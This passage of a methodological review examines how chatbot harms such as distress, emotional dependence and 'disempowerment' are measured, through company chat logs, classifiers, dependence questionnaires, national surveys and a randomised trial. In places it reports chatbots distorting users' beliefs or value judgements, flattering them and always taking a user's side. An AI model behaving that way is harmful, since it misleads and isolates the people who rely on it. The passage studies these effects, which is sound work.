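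Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because many users never return to tell Claude what happened, and people who adopt a false belief may not realise it. That is plausible, but assumes most of the detections are correct. They tested the detectors on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a detector prone to false positives would have flagged many more conversations, but a detector that flags 0.018% of conversations could be wrong every time and still have a false-positive rate of only about one in 5,500.

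They tested the main ratings more thoroughly, on 50 conversations that one person had also rated. The model gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But errors of one level matter a great deal when estimating how common severe cases are. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated one moderate case in ten as severe, these errors would make up more than half of the severe cases. Severe cases wrongly rated as moderate would offset some of this, but 50 conversations are too few to show how much.

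The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so if many programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if nobody else's conversations changed.

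Sharma and colleagues examined how users felt about such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those with actualized reality distortion. Approval was well below average when users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, often because they had expressed regret. The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and a rating doesn't show which reply someone liked. Even so, a company that relied on user ratings to find harm would probably miss any that users hadn't noticed.

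In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers applied the same classifiers to the whole period, so a change in definitions can't explain the rise. But they couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started giving ratings. For instance, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have complained about them less, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

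### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI's figures count users and Anthropic's count conversations, so they can't show which chatbot has more users in distress. Someone in crisis who starts 20 conversations in a week could be counted 20 times in Anthropic's sample but only once in OpenAI's weekly total.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, show how much estimates of overreliance depend on whether conversations or messages are counted. They studied 114 conversations from 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, looking for signs of emotional overreliance such as repeatedly seeking comfort from the chatbot or deferring to its judgement. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They also found evidence of harm in 10.5% of the conversations.

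A low rate per message can produce a high rate per conversation. If every message independently had a 9.8% chance of showing a sign, 64% of conversations with ten user messages would contain at least one. The rate per conversation therefore rises as conversations get longer, even if the rate per message stays the same.

In a more recent study of Claude, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. This prevents heavy users from dominating the results, but it doesn't give the share of users who had a worrying conversation during the period. If a user had one such conversation out of 20, a random pick would miss it 19 times out of 20.

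### The arithmetic of rare events

As with flagged chatbot replies, a smaller share of flags is correct when the problem is rare. If 1,000 of a million users (0.1%) are in severe distress, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would correctly flag 900 of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
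|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,899 flags (47%) are correct. A company that used the share of users flagged as its estimate of the share in distress would report 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

How many false positives are acceptable depends on what the flags are for. Anthropic uses a small model to scan active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, so it can direct people to support. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so it makes sense to accept many false positives to miss fewer people. Counting the flags from a classifier tuned this way would greatly inflate an estimate of prevalence. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, but it does not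 publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its estimates.

If researchers know those two values, they can correct the estimate with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of people flagged. The denominator adjusts for missed cases and for the fact that only people who are not in distress can be false positives. In the example, (0.001899 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899 gives the correct answer of 0.1%.

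The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity. The next table shows how the result changes when researchers apply different assumptions to the same 1,899 flags.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0.211% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.100% |
| 90% | 99.85% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 99.8% | −0.011% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 0.150% |

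At a specificity of 99.8%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,000 people, more than the total number flagged, so the corrected estimate would be negative. Researchers could therefore rule out 99.8%, but not 99.85%, which would cut the estimate by more than half. A large error in sensitivity matters less. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% when the true value is 90% raises the estimate by half.

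The same calculation shows how uncertain OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania could be. If that figure is the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.93%, or false positives alone would exceed 0.07%. With a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be about 0.02%. If there were no false positives but the classifier missed half of the cases, it would be 0.14%. OpenAI may have corrected its estimates or checked the flags in some other way, but it doesn't say so.

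People would have to check about 100,000 ordinary users' conversations to establish a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.02 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues' test set of 50 conversations is far too small for this. Even if a classifier made no false positives on 50 ordinary conversations, its false-positive rate could be as high as 6%.

It would be easier to check a random sample of the flags. If clinicians confirmed 47% of the sample, researchers could conclude that the classifier had correctly flagged 0.09% of users. They would still have to estimate how many cases it had missed. In the example, only about one in 10,000 unflagged users is in distress, so clinicians might check thousands without finding any. They could improve their chances by concentrating on users who scored just below the classifier's threshold.

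False positives also accumulate when a company counts users with at least one flagged conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, someone who has two conversations a week has a 0.02% chance of being wrongly flagged each week, while someone who has 100 has a 1% chance. Heavy users will therefore appear more distressed than light users even if they are equally well. Phang and colleagues note a similar problem with long conversations, because their method flagged a whole conversation if any message triggered a classifier.

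This sensitivity to small errors is a particular problem for diffuse harm. Suppose distress is normally distributed and 0.15% of users are above the threshold. If everyone's distress rises by 0.05 standard deviations, that share rises to about 0.18%. A drop in specificity of less than 0.03 percentage points would have the same effect on the share of users flagged. A company could easily mistake one for the other after a minor change to its classifier.

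### What logs leave out

Logs contain little about a user's life outside the chat. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may have stopped seeing his friends, or his wife may work night shifts. If he mentions neither, the two cases can look identical. A classifier can therefore detect attachment, but not always whether the attachment has displaced other parts of the user's life and become dependence.

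It is also hard to tell how distressed someone was before they started using the chatbot. Their first message might describe years of depression, but it might also be something unrelated to their mood, such as a request for a recipe. Someone who first mentions feeling hopeless after six months of use may have become depressed during that time, or may have been depressed all along and only then trusted the chatbot enough to say so.

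When someone stops using the product, their log ends without showing why. They may have recovered, found a therapist, switched to another chatbot or become too ill to type. If a chatbot upset its most vulnerable users so much that they left, the weekly rate of distress measured from its logs would fall. Staff surveys similarly miss exhausted call handlers who have already quit, although their employer knows who has left.

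Many users also never describe the harm. The woman whose chatbot always takes her side against her sister may think it is giving her good advice. Sharma and colleagues found no actualized value judgement distortion in their sample of 1.5 million conversations, but they point out that people can gradually lose touch with their own values without noticing.

Reading conversations one at a time makes slow changes even harder to see. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution for emergencies. When a user shows signs of serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a model writes a short note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. These notes wouldn't reveal gradual changes, such as a user talking to ChatGPT slightly more each month while mentioning friends less often.

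Evidence of benefit has the same gaps. Anthropic found that people expressed more positive feelings as their conversations with Claude about personal problems went on. Claude might have cheered them up, but people also often become more polite as they wrap up a conversation, and those who were annoyed may have left early. Even if their mood improved, the log can't show whether they still felt better the next morning.

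### How common distress is and how much the chatbot causes

Even a perfectly accurate prevalence figure would not show how much distress a chatbot causes. If logs show that 1,500 out of a million users expressed suicidal intent in a given week, all 1,500 might have been suicidal without the chatbot. Alternatively, 1,800 might have been suicidal without it, and the chatbot helped 300 of them, or 1,300 might have been, and the chatbot made another 200 people suicidal.

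Researchers can't calculate the attributable fraction from this figure either, because the 1,500 are people who already show signs of the outcome, not people exposed to a hazard. The figure for emotional attachment is more directly tied to the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it doesn't show whether the attachment made those users worse off. A lonely man might talk to ChatGPT instead of a friend, or because he has nobody else to talk to.

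Comparing users with the general population would help only a little. National surveys usually ask about suicidal thoughts over the past year, while OpenAI counts people who write about suicidal plans or intentions in a single week. Even if the definitions matched, ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and many other ways, and some people come to it because they are already in distress.

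A company's prevalence figure for suicidal thoughts can even move in the wrong direction. It would rise if a more patient and trustworthy chatbot led more users to disclose such thoughts, and fall if users learned not to mention suicide because the chatbot responded coldly. A regulator that rewarded low figures would therefore encourage companies to build colder chatbots.

Logs are more useful for deciding how much help to provide than for estimating how much distress a chatbot causes. If more than a million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT, its replies to them matter whether or not it contributed to their distress.

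### Privacy and outside access

Chat logs may reveal things that a questionnaire like HSE's can't, but they can be even more private than emails, so researchers try to analyse them without reading them. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers and kept the resulting categories but not the conversations. This protects users, but nobody can check whether a surprising result came from a classifier error. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may differ from the ones they wanted to measure.

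Users may also write less freely if they think someone is watching. In 2025, OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to others to the police after human review, but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. If users expected a police visit, some would stop mentioning suicide, which would lower the measured rate and give the company fewer chances to help.

Outside researchers usually can't check a company's figures because they don't have the logs. In 2026, Anthropic tested a way round this with teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers wrote questions and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. The teams received totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, but never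 saw the conversations.

Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish findings that made the company look bad. Anthropic redacted or removed groups covering between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published data, but they could not.

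This is progress, but the researchers still depended on Anthropic to run the analysis and decide what to release, and on Claude to interpret the conversations. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. A question about signs of dependence would therefore need a clear option for "none". Claude's summaries can also make safety problems sound worse than they are. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

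The pilot also couldn't follow people over time, because each study used its own random sample of conversations from a single period. Testing whether attachment predicts later loneliness would require linking each person's conversations over many months, which would make the data much easier to trace back to them.

Users can donate their conversations directly to researchers, without going through the company. Nguyen and colleagues analysed data from a survey of 303 companion app users, 167 of whom agreed to share their chats. Because the researchers had the full text, five people could label the conversations by hand and test classifiers against those labels. The researchers could also link the chats to the same people's survey answers, which is impossible with the totals that companies publish. But 45% of those surveyed didn't donate, and people with the most painful or embarrassing conversations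 may have been the least willing to share them. After removing incomplete records and conversations that were purely role-play, the researchers had 110 people left, far too few to estimate how common a problem is if it affects one user in a thousand.

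## Questionnaires and surveys of chatbot users

A chat log leaves out most of a user's life, but researchers can ask the user about it. New questionnaires measure dependence on chatbots, while older ones measure depression, loneliness or wellbeing in anyone. Researchers can only use the older ones to compare users with non-users, because questions about chatbot dependence don't apply to people who don't use chatbots.

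### Scales for dependence on chatbots

Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven dependence scales. One of the earliest, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, has 11 items modelled on the symptoms of internet gaming disorder, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lists that disorder only as a condition for further study. The scale's developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that people answered consistently across items and when they retook the test. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026), 301 adults completed a Turkish version, and all 11 items measured a single factor.

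Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, also started from gaming disorder but added material from interviews and focus groups. They tested a long version of their questionnaire on 1,508 adults in China and the United States, then kept the item that best represented each of nine symptoms. A second sample of 1,426 people completed the short version, PUGenAIS-9. Its items cover the past year and include feeling insecure without access to AI, using it to escape from problems, and trying but failing to cut down.

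Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, argue that addiction criteria suit chatbots poorly, because people may have good reasons to rely on one. They wrote 26 statements based on their own theory of that reliance and tried them out on 27 people. They then surveyed British adults, using half of the 526 usable responses to find which items belonged together and the other half to check the result. Twelve items remained, in two groups of six:

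- instrumental dependency, such as feeling uneasy about making decisions without the chatbot
- relationship dependency, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion

Users rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Cronbach's alpha was 0.84 for the instrumental items and 0.91 for the relationship items, so both sets of items are internally consistent. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores were satisfactorily stable when 55 people took the test twice, a week apart, though a week is too short to show whether dependence lasts.

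Researchers have not yet tied a score on any of these scales to a clinical diagnosis. Sun and colleagues used a statistical method to sort people into four profiles and called the top one "high risk". It contained about 5% of one sample and 10% of the other. The method groups people with similar answers, so it can produce a top group whether or not anyone in it is ill. Other scales give much higher figures, such as the 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates who showed addictive patterns of use in a survey cited by Vasiliu. The scales and thresholds differ so much that such percentages are little help in judging which population is more dependent.

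### What a high score means

Suppose a translator agrees with all six of the LLM-D12's instrumental items because a chatbot has doubled her output. She prefers working with it, consults it first and feels less sure of a phrase without it. She scores 5, above the British sample's average of 3.5, although she has lost nothing she values. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency, as they use the term, doesn't necessarily mean dysfunction, so a newspaper that reported her score as a sign of addiction would be misusing the scale.

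Many individual items have both a worrying and an innocent explanation.

| Item, paraphrased | Scale | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt insecure without access to AI | PUGenAIS-9 | Withdrawal | The service failed before a deadline |
| I hid my AI use from others | PUGenAIS-9 | Shame about a habit | Colleagues look down on it |
| I consult it first about decisions | LLM-D12 | Loss of judgement | It gives useful advice |
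| I tell it about my private life | LLM-D12 | Attachment | It needs the details to answer a medical question |

In Sun and colleagues' data, the item closest to actual harm, about serious problems at school or work caused by time spent on AI, had the lowest average score of the nine. The item about finding it difficult not to use AI while doing something else had the highest, but a high score on it could reflect either compulsion or ordinary use of AI at work.

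The LLM-D12 may also partly measure enthusiasm for AI. In the British sample, a favourable attitude to AI predicted both kinds of dependency more strongly than internet addiction did. Enthusiasts are more likely to agree that a chatbot is rewarding, though they may well be more likely to become dependent too.

Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of what they say. Eight of the 26 original statements were reverse-worded, so that agreement indicated less dependency. Seven of these failed an early check that people with higher overall scores also gave higher answers to the item. No normally worded item failed, so the wording may have been the cause. Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that the items they dropped resemble symptoms of internet or social media addiction, and take this as evidence that chatbot dependency is something different. Coşkun Aslan and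 colleagues then removed the one remaining reverse-worded item from the Turkish version, so a person who strongly agreed with every statement would get the maximum score.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many had adapted their items from scales for addiction to smartphones, social media, computers and, in one case, fast food. The items often didn't match the concept they were supposed to measure. Of six studies that defined the problem as emotional dependence, four measured it with items about addictive behaviour, and only one clearly measured emotional dependence. One scale's "functional dependence" factor mostly measured trust in what the chatbot wrote.

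Dagnino and colleagues conclude that most scale developers assume problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming instead of testing whether it does. Vasiliu calls this a risk of tautology, since researchers may find an addiction because they wrote the items to describe one. Good statistics don't remove this risk. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* reworded a six-item scale for conversational AI to ask about "generative AI", which can include image generators, and the new version still had an alpha of 0.85.

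The psychologist Liam Satchell and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 by rewording social media addiction scales to refer to spending time with friends. Scores on the reworded version were stable over four weeks and correlated plausibly with personality traits. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% of the 807 participants counted as addicted to spending time with friends.

### The dispute over chatbot addiction

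Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that nobody has established "ChatGPT addiction". They say the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that existing research provides no robust evidence of these. They compare the idea to earlier moral panics about new technologies, and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

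A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions of attachment and problematic use, according to Dolan (2026) in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*. Attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other priorities or carrying on despite real harm. The studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but not that the bonds amount to attachment or to a distinct addiction. The review is not exhaustive, and the records of its original database search were lost, so stronger evidence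 may exist elsewhere.

Shen (2026), who studied users' own accounts of their chatbot use, replies that researchers should neither treat everyday behaviour as illness nor leave real problems undiagnosed. Neuroscience News's summary of the study lists chest pain, anxiety when offline, and time with the chatbot replacing sleep and relationships. The University of British Columbia, where Shen is a doctoral student, announced the findings in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame.

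Vasiliu gives another example of apparent withdrawal, in which users on a Reddit forum described grief, anger and distress after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. These reactions could be withdrawal, but people also grieve when they lose a partner and get angry when a company removes a feature they like. In attachment theory, distress at separation is a sign of a bond rather than an illness.

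These accounts show that some people suffer, but not how many, because they come from people with a problem to describe. The word "addiction" may also influence what users report. To Vima reports that in a study of 824 adult Instagram users, many readily called themselves addicted once someone had suggested it, even if they had no real symptoms.

One of Vasiliu's cases suggests that the content of the conversations can matter more than chatbot use itself. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters who resembled caring sisters and dropped the romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days without giving up the chatbot, though a single recovery proves little.

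The evidence supports the claim that some users lose control of their chatbot use and are worse off for it, but not yet a separate diagnosis of chatbot addiction. That diagnosis is secondary for diffuse harm, because someone can become slightly lonelier without meeting any criterion for addiction. Separate questions about control, sleep, work and friendships would be more useful than a total score that combines them with enthusiasm for chatbots.

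### Rewriting an item as a question about the product

One item in the LLM-D12 reads, "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others." This combines a benefit with a possible harm. A widower with nobody to call and a woman who has stopped calling her sister could both agree strongly, and the company couldn't learn from either answer what to change.

A workplace-style version might be: "In the past month, when you discussed a personal problem, how often did the chatbot encourage you to talk to someone you know?" The options would run from "never" to "always", with a separate one for people who had not discussed a personal problem. Without that option, those people would have to answer "never". COPSOQ's developers had this difficulty with their questions about support.

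Like the questions about call handlers' breaks, the new question points to a remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to admit that they are lonely. If users agree, researchers can also compare the answers with chat logs, whereas no log can show how much someone needs other people.

Chatbot companies can use such questions more effectively than employers because they can average answers from far more people. Suppose that only 1% of the variation in answers is between versions of a chatbot, and the rest is between users of the same version. A company would then need about 300 users per version for a reliability of 0.75, by the formula used for workplace averages. A chatbot company could survey that many users in an afternoon, whereas call centre teams are too small.

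But the rewritten question no longer measures attachment or loneliness, so a good score wouldn't show that users were well. Researchers would have to show separately that people whose chatbots encourage them to see friends are less lonely later. That encouragement might even hurt someone with no friends.

Users may also describe a chatbot's behaviour inaccurately. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may remember it as more supportive than it was, and few people would notice flattery they enjoyed. Survey questions about a chatbot therefore work best for behaviour that is easy to notice. A company would still need another way to find users who are already in trouble.

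### Surveys of depression and wellbeing

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) reports the largest survey so far, of 20,847 adults from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in April and May 2025. Participants came from commercial survey panels, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the national population. The survey measured depression with the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often they had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression.

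In the sample, 10.3% used AI every day. Of these, 32.0% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, sex, income and other characteristics, daily users had an odds ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

An odds ratio of 1.29 means that daily users had 29% higher odds of depression, where odds are the number of people with the condition divided by the number without it. Starting from a share of 25.9%, odds 29% higher correspond to a share of about 31%, so daily users were about 20% more likely to be depressed (a relative risk of about 1.2), not 29%. If daily use caused the whole difference, which this survey can't show, it would account for about 2% of all cases.

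The difference in average scores was also small. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The heaviest users don't appear to fare worst, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Together, these differences would add about 0.1 points to the national average, or 0.015 standard deviations. That is less than a third of the shift in the earlier example of diffuse harm.

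The link was strongest at ages 45 to 64, with an odds ratio of 1.54, and was not statistically significant among people aged 18 to 24 or over 64. Personal use was linked to slightly higher depression scores, but use for work or school was not.

Perlis and colleagues checked whether social media could explain the result, and found that adjusting for it made no difference. But only 20% of their sample reported using social media daily, which seems far too low for the United States. If the measure was faulty, the adjustment may not have removed much of social media's influence.

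The rate of depression is also surprisingly high. About 26% of the sample scored 10 or more, while the US National Center for Health Statistics found 13% with the same test and cut-off in 2021 to 2023. Opt-in panels may attract unhappier people, and some participants click at random to collect their payment. Those who click at random will often appear to be both depressed and daily users. Suppose that 3% of a sample answers at random, and that among the rest 10% use AI daily and 25% are depressed, with no link between the two. The survey would still find an odds ratio of about 1.2. Researchers can remove some careless participants with attention checks, but even a few who pass can distort the result when the effect is this small.

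*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. It measured wellbeing with six items covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. More intensive users had higher wellbeing on average. However, people who said companionship was their main purpose had lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Researchers who asked only about the amount of use could have concluded that Character.AI was good for everyone.

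### Why the surveys can't settle direction

Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with AI causing depression, depression leading people to use AI, and neither causing the other. It is plausible that depression leads people to use AI, because many people use chatbots for help with their mental health. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought emotional support, coping advice or similar help from it. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

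A chatbot could even relieve depression and still appear harmful in a survey. Suppose that 2,600 of 10,000 people are depressed, and that 16% of the depressed people start using a chatbot every day, compared with 8% of the others. That makes 416 daily users who are depressed and 592 who aren't. If the chatbot cures three in ten of the depressed users and harms nobody, 291 of the 1,008 daily users are still depressed, or 29%, compared with 24% of everyone else. The odds ratio is 1.27, almost the same as in the American survey.

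Low wellbeing could also reduce chatbot use. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive users had higher wellbeing, but this could be because people in low spirits lose interest in their hobbies, including talking to invented characters.

Following the same people over time helps show which change came first. Vasiliu describes a Chinese study that surveyed 5,057 adolescents, with an average age of 13, and 3,843 of them again a semester later. The share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17.1% to 24.2%. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to be dependent later, but dependence at the start did not predict later anxiety and depression. Using AI to escape from problems or for company partly explained the link, while using it for entertainment or as a tool did not.

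Surveying the same people twice gives better evidence than a single survey, and the results suggest that distress leads to dependence. They don't show that chatbots are harmless, because one semester may be too short for harm to develop. The dependence scale had only five items, adapted from a measure of smartphone addiction. About a quarter of the people in the first survey were missing from the second, which could have changed the share classed as dependent even if nobody's habits had changed. With only two surveys, it is also hard to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

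*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. It treated conversation, advice, programming, translation and other uses separately, which avoids averaging a lonely person's nightly chats with a programmer's requests for code. It also considered loneliness as a possible link between use and wellbeing. But a panel can still mislead if something else changes between surveys, a problem that only random assignment deals with directly. For example, someone who loses their job may then use a chatbot more and become depressed, without the chatbot causing the depression.

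### Recalled and logged use

All of these surveys depend on people's memory of their use, which is unreliable. In 2021, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with logs, and found a correlation of only about 0.4. Scores on scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use.

If people's errors in reporting their chatbot use are unrelated to their mood, they make real effects look smaller. A true correlation of 0.20 between chatbot use and distress would appear as about 0.08 (0.20 × 0.4). If the errors depend on mood, they can produce a correlation where none exists. A man who feels guilty about his evenings with a chatbot may overestimate them, while a more cheerful user forgets hers. Heavy users would then seem to be unhappier, even if both people spent the same amount of time with chatbots.

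The reasons people give for using a chatbot also seem to differ from the use recorded in their logs. Only 11.8% of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with a chatbot. Of the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classed as companionship.

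The true share of people who use the app for companionship probably lies between the lowest and highest figures. Asking users to choose one main purpose misses those for whom companionship is a secondary purpose. Counting donated conversations can overstate the share, because donors provided about 20 each on average and a single companionship conversation was enough for a donor to count. Some of those conversations were role-play, which may not have involved a relationship with the chatbot.

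Questionnaires are still useful when logs are available, because one company's log omits time spent on rival products and can record two hours of use when someone has just left a window open. The best approach is to ask a random sample of users for permission to link their logs to their answers, then compare those who agree with those who refuse. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 21% of participants donated chats, so a linked sample may differ considerably from the full one.

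### Minors, heavy users and different countries

Surveys of adults leave out children, the group many parents worry about most. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested a scale on 19,484 Chinese students in Grades 4 to 9, roughly ages 9 to 15, who had all used generative AI. Surveys in schools can reach children whom online panels exclude, but pupils answering in a classroom may not admit to using AI if their teacher has banned it for homework. A ten-year-old may also struggle to judge whether she has "neglected other activities", because adults plan most of her day.

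More than half of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed used university students, who are easier to recruit. The results may therefore reflect students' concerns, such as essay deadlines, more than those of other users, such as loneliness in retirement.

Users who are very attached to a chatbot are too rare to study in a general survey. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. About 9,500 people in the American survey had used AI at least once. Even if all of them used ChatGPT every week, only about 14 would show such attachment.

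Researchers can recruit heavy users, but the sample then underrepresents ordinary ones. The Turkish LLM-D12 study required participants to use a chatbot daily or report meaningful reliance on one, and the researchers favoured well-educated people, so the sample's average is a poor benchmark for the public. A better design would recruit a larger share of heavy users than the population contains, then give each of them less weight when estimating national figures.

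Comparisons between countries are even riskier. The table shows how Sun and colleagues' second sample divided into their four profiles.

| Profile | United States (726 people) | China (700 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 53% | 15% |
| Low risk | 18% | 43% |
| Moderate risk | 13% | 37% |
| High risk | 15% | 4% |

Americans were more than three times as likely as Chinese participants to be in the high-risk group, but also more than three times as likely to be in the minimal-risk group. Habits may really be more extreme in the United States. Alternatively, Chinese participants may prefer the middle of a rating scale, or the two recruitment websites may attract different people.

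Researchers test for measurement invariance to try to separate real differences between groups from differences in how people answer. A scale is fully invariant across countries if people with the same underlying level of dependence give the same answers on average, whatever their country. Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the scale was stable across nationalities, but their results support only partial invariance, after they allowed four of the nine items to differ between nationalities. The scale was fully invariant between men and women, so comparisons between the sexes are safer.

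The LLM-D12 has similar difficulties. The Turkish version has 11 items instead of 12, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the British ones. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) adds a Spanish version, but an item may mean different things in different places even when translated faithfully. For example, confiding in a chatbot may mean something different where people usually discuss their troubles with family than where they keep them private. Until the scales pass stricter tests, they are safer for tracking one country over time than for ranking countries by dependence.

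## Experiments that test whether chatbots change wellbeing

Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may make them lonelier. The researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter, according to 404 Media. Because the study was a survey, it can't rule out a third factor, such as divorce, that causes both loneliness and chatbot use.

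Experiments assign people at random to use the chatbot or not. If 2,000 people are split this way into two equal groups, both groups will have roughly the same number of recently divorced people, and they will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If nobody drops out, a difference in loneliness between the groups that is too large to be chance must result from the assignment.

Random assignment guards against confounding only in comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. If participants in a randomised trial choose how long to chat, a comparison of heavy and light users has the same weaknesses as a survey.

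### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the companion to the log analysis by Phang and colleagues. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set non-personal topics or whatever they liked, making nine groups of about 109 people.

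Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Some of the main findings are better supported than others.

| Finding | What decided who was in each group |
|---|---|
| Personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, compared with open-ended conversations | Chance |
| Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use | Chance for voice or text, participants for amount of use |
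| Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and socialised less | Participants |

The last finding received much of the attention, but it is the weakest evidence that chatbots cause harm, because someone whose month went badly might have talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result. The second finding has a similar problem, because people who choose to talk aloud to a chatbot for half an hour may differ from people who choose to type for that long.

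Even the effects of assignment are doubtful. In one of the researchers' analyses, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any outcome. Another analysis found significant effects, but with 4,896 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom reflect how many independent pieces of information an analysis has, and 4,896 is exactly 981 × 5 − 9, which suggests that the analysis treated five sets of answers from each person as if they came from five people. Someone who is lonely one week is usually lonely the next, so the extra answers add little information. If a person's answers had a correlation of 0.8 from week to week, the true margin of error would be about twice as large as one calculated this way.

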